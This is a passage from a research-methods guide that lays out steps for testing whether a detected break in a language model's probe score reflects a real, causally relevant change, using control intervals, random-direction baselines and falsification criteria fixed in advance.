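3. For each break, find a control interval of the same length in a response without a break, at a similar position and in a similar kind of passage.
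4. Keep the text fixed and reset the score to its earlier level at every token from 371 until the model answers. Measure the log-odds of the new answer over the old one, and run a separate test in which the model writes freely.
5. Repeat step 4 with at least 100 random directions, a direction that failed validation and a full replacement of the hidden state.
6. Measure the head profiles in both windows, and in windows the same distance apart around the control interval.

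The researcher needs to intervene across the whole interval because the true change may have come well before or after the detected token. The random directions should include some along which hidden states vary about as much as they do along w. Jiang used random directions along which the variance was within 20% of the variance along the probe direction. Because responses to the same question are not independent, the researcher should calculate uncertainty by resampling whole questions, as *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* does.

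The researcher should also write down what would count against each claim before seeing the results.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A represented value changed | Refitted probes break in the same interval, and control intervals show no such shift | The break disappears with refitted probes, or the control intervals show an equal shift |
| The value affects the output | Resetting the score restores the old answer more than nearly all the random directions do | Resetting has almost no effect, although full replacement works and a refitted probe can no longer find the new value |
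| Different components took over | Head profiles differ more across breaks than across control intervals, and removing each set of heads matters mainly on its own side | The extra difference across breaks is smaller than a minimum fixed in advance |

The minimum in the last row prevents a weak experiment from passing as evidence of no switch. Suppose the researcher set a minimum of 0.20, and the head profiles before and after a break have an average correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.55 for those on either side of a control interval. If the difference of 0.05 has a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.13, the result counts against a switch of the minimum size. If the 95% interval runs from −0.15 to 0.25, the experiment is inconclusive and needs more questions.
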